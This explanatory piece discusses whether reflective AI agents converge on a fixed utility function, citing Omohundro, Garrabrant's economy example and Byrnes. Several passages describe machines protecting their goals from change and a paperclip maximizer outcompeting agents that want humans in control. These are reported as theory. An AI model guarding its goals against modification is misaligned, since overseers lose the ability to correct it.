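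All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent could choose terribly for a million rounds and still meet both conditions. The theory doesn't show how long learning must take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes a similar gap in logical induction, an earlier theory of probability under limited computation that partly inspired this one. The agent also ignores the effect of its choices on later rounds. When two such agents play each other, the theory doesn't determine what they will do. They may settle on almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

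### Must reflective agents settle on one utility function?

An agent can satisfy the axioms with one utility function today and another next year. Omohundro thought self-improving machines would become consistent and also protect their utility functions from change.

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* questions whether every mind would become a VNM agent, meaning one that forever maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function. This is a stronger condition than satisfying the axioms. People who believe they ought to be VNM agents get better at acting like them, and language models may imitate what people have written about such agents. Part of any convergence could therefore be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and minds that adopted a different ideal might get better at following that one.

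Its most concrete alternative is an economy, an example it credits to the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant. Suppose Ann has £110 and wants a park, Bob has £100 and wants a market, and the town builds whatever the higher bidder wants, which is the park. Now suppose there might be a flood, which would prevent the town from building either. Ann fears floods and spends £50 preparing for one, so if the year is dry, Bob outbids her and the town builds the market. The possibility of a flood has reversed the town's choice between the other two outcomes, which violates independence. No fixed utility function describes an economy, because influence keeps passing from one person to another, yet economies have grown steadily better at producing what people want.

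One reader of the essay compares choosing a life to designing a vase. A designer wants it light, strong, cheap and beautiful, but she can't say how much strength she would give up for beauty until she has several good vases in front of her. If she decides beforehand how much each quality matters, she may rule out the vase she would have liked best. A designer who learns her preferences as she works could still satisfy the axioms each time she makes a choice, so the example is an argument against settling on a utility function early, not against having one.

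The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates two reasons to expect convergence: competition and reflection. He considers the argument from competition close to true by definition. Other things being equal, a machine that cares only about making paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control, so agents that care only about the distant future will tend to have the most influence on it. He is more sceptical about reflection, because an agent that thinks about changing itself will judge the change by what it wants now. If it wants to be honest or follow certain norms, it has as much reason to protect those wants as a paperclip maximizer has to protect its own.

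The essay expresses uncertainty even about competition. A machine that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might need help from other researchers it couldn't supervise all the time. It might get better results by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, and who would therefore have aims of their own.

The essay acknowledges that there is no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from invaders, thieves and people who would manipulate its central bank. But there is also no account of how an agent with a fixed utility function would stop new goals from taking over parts of its own processor.
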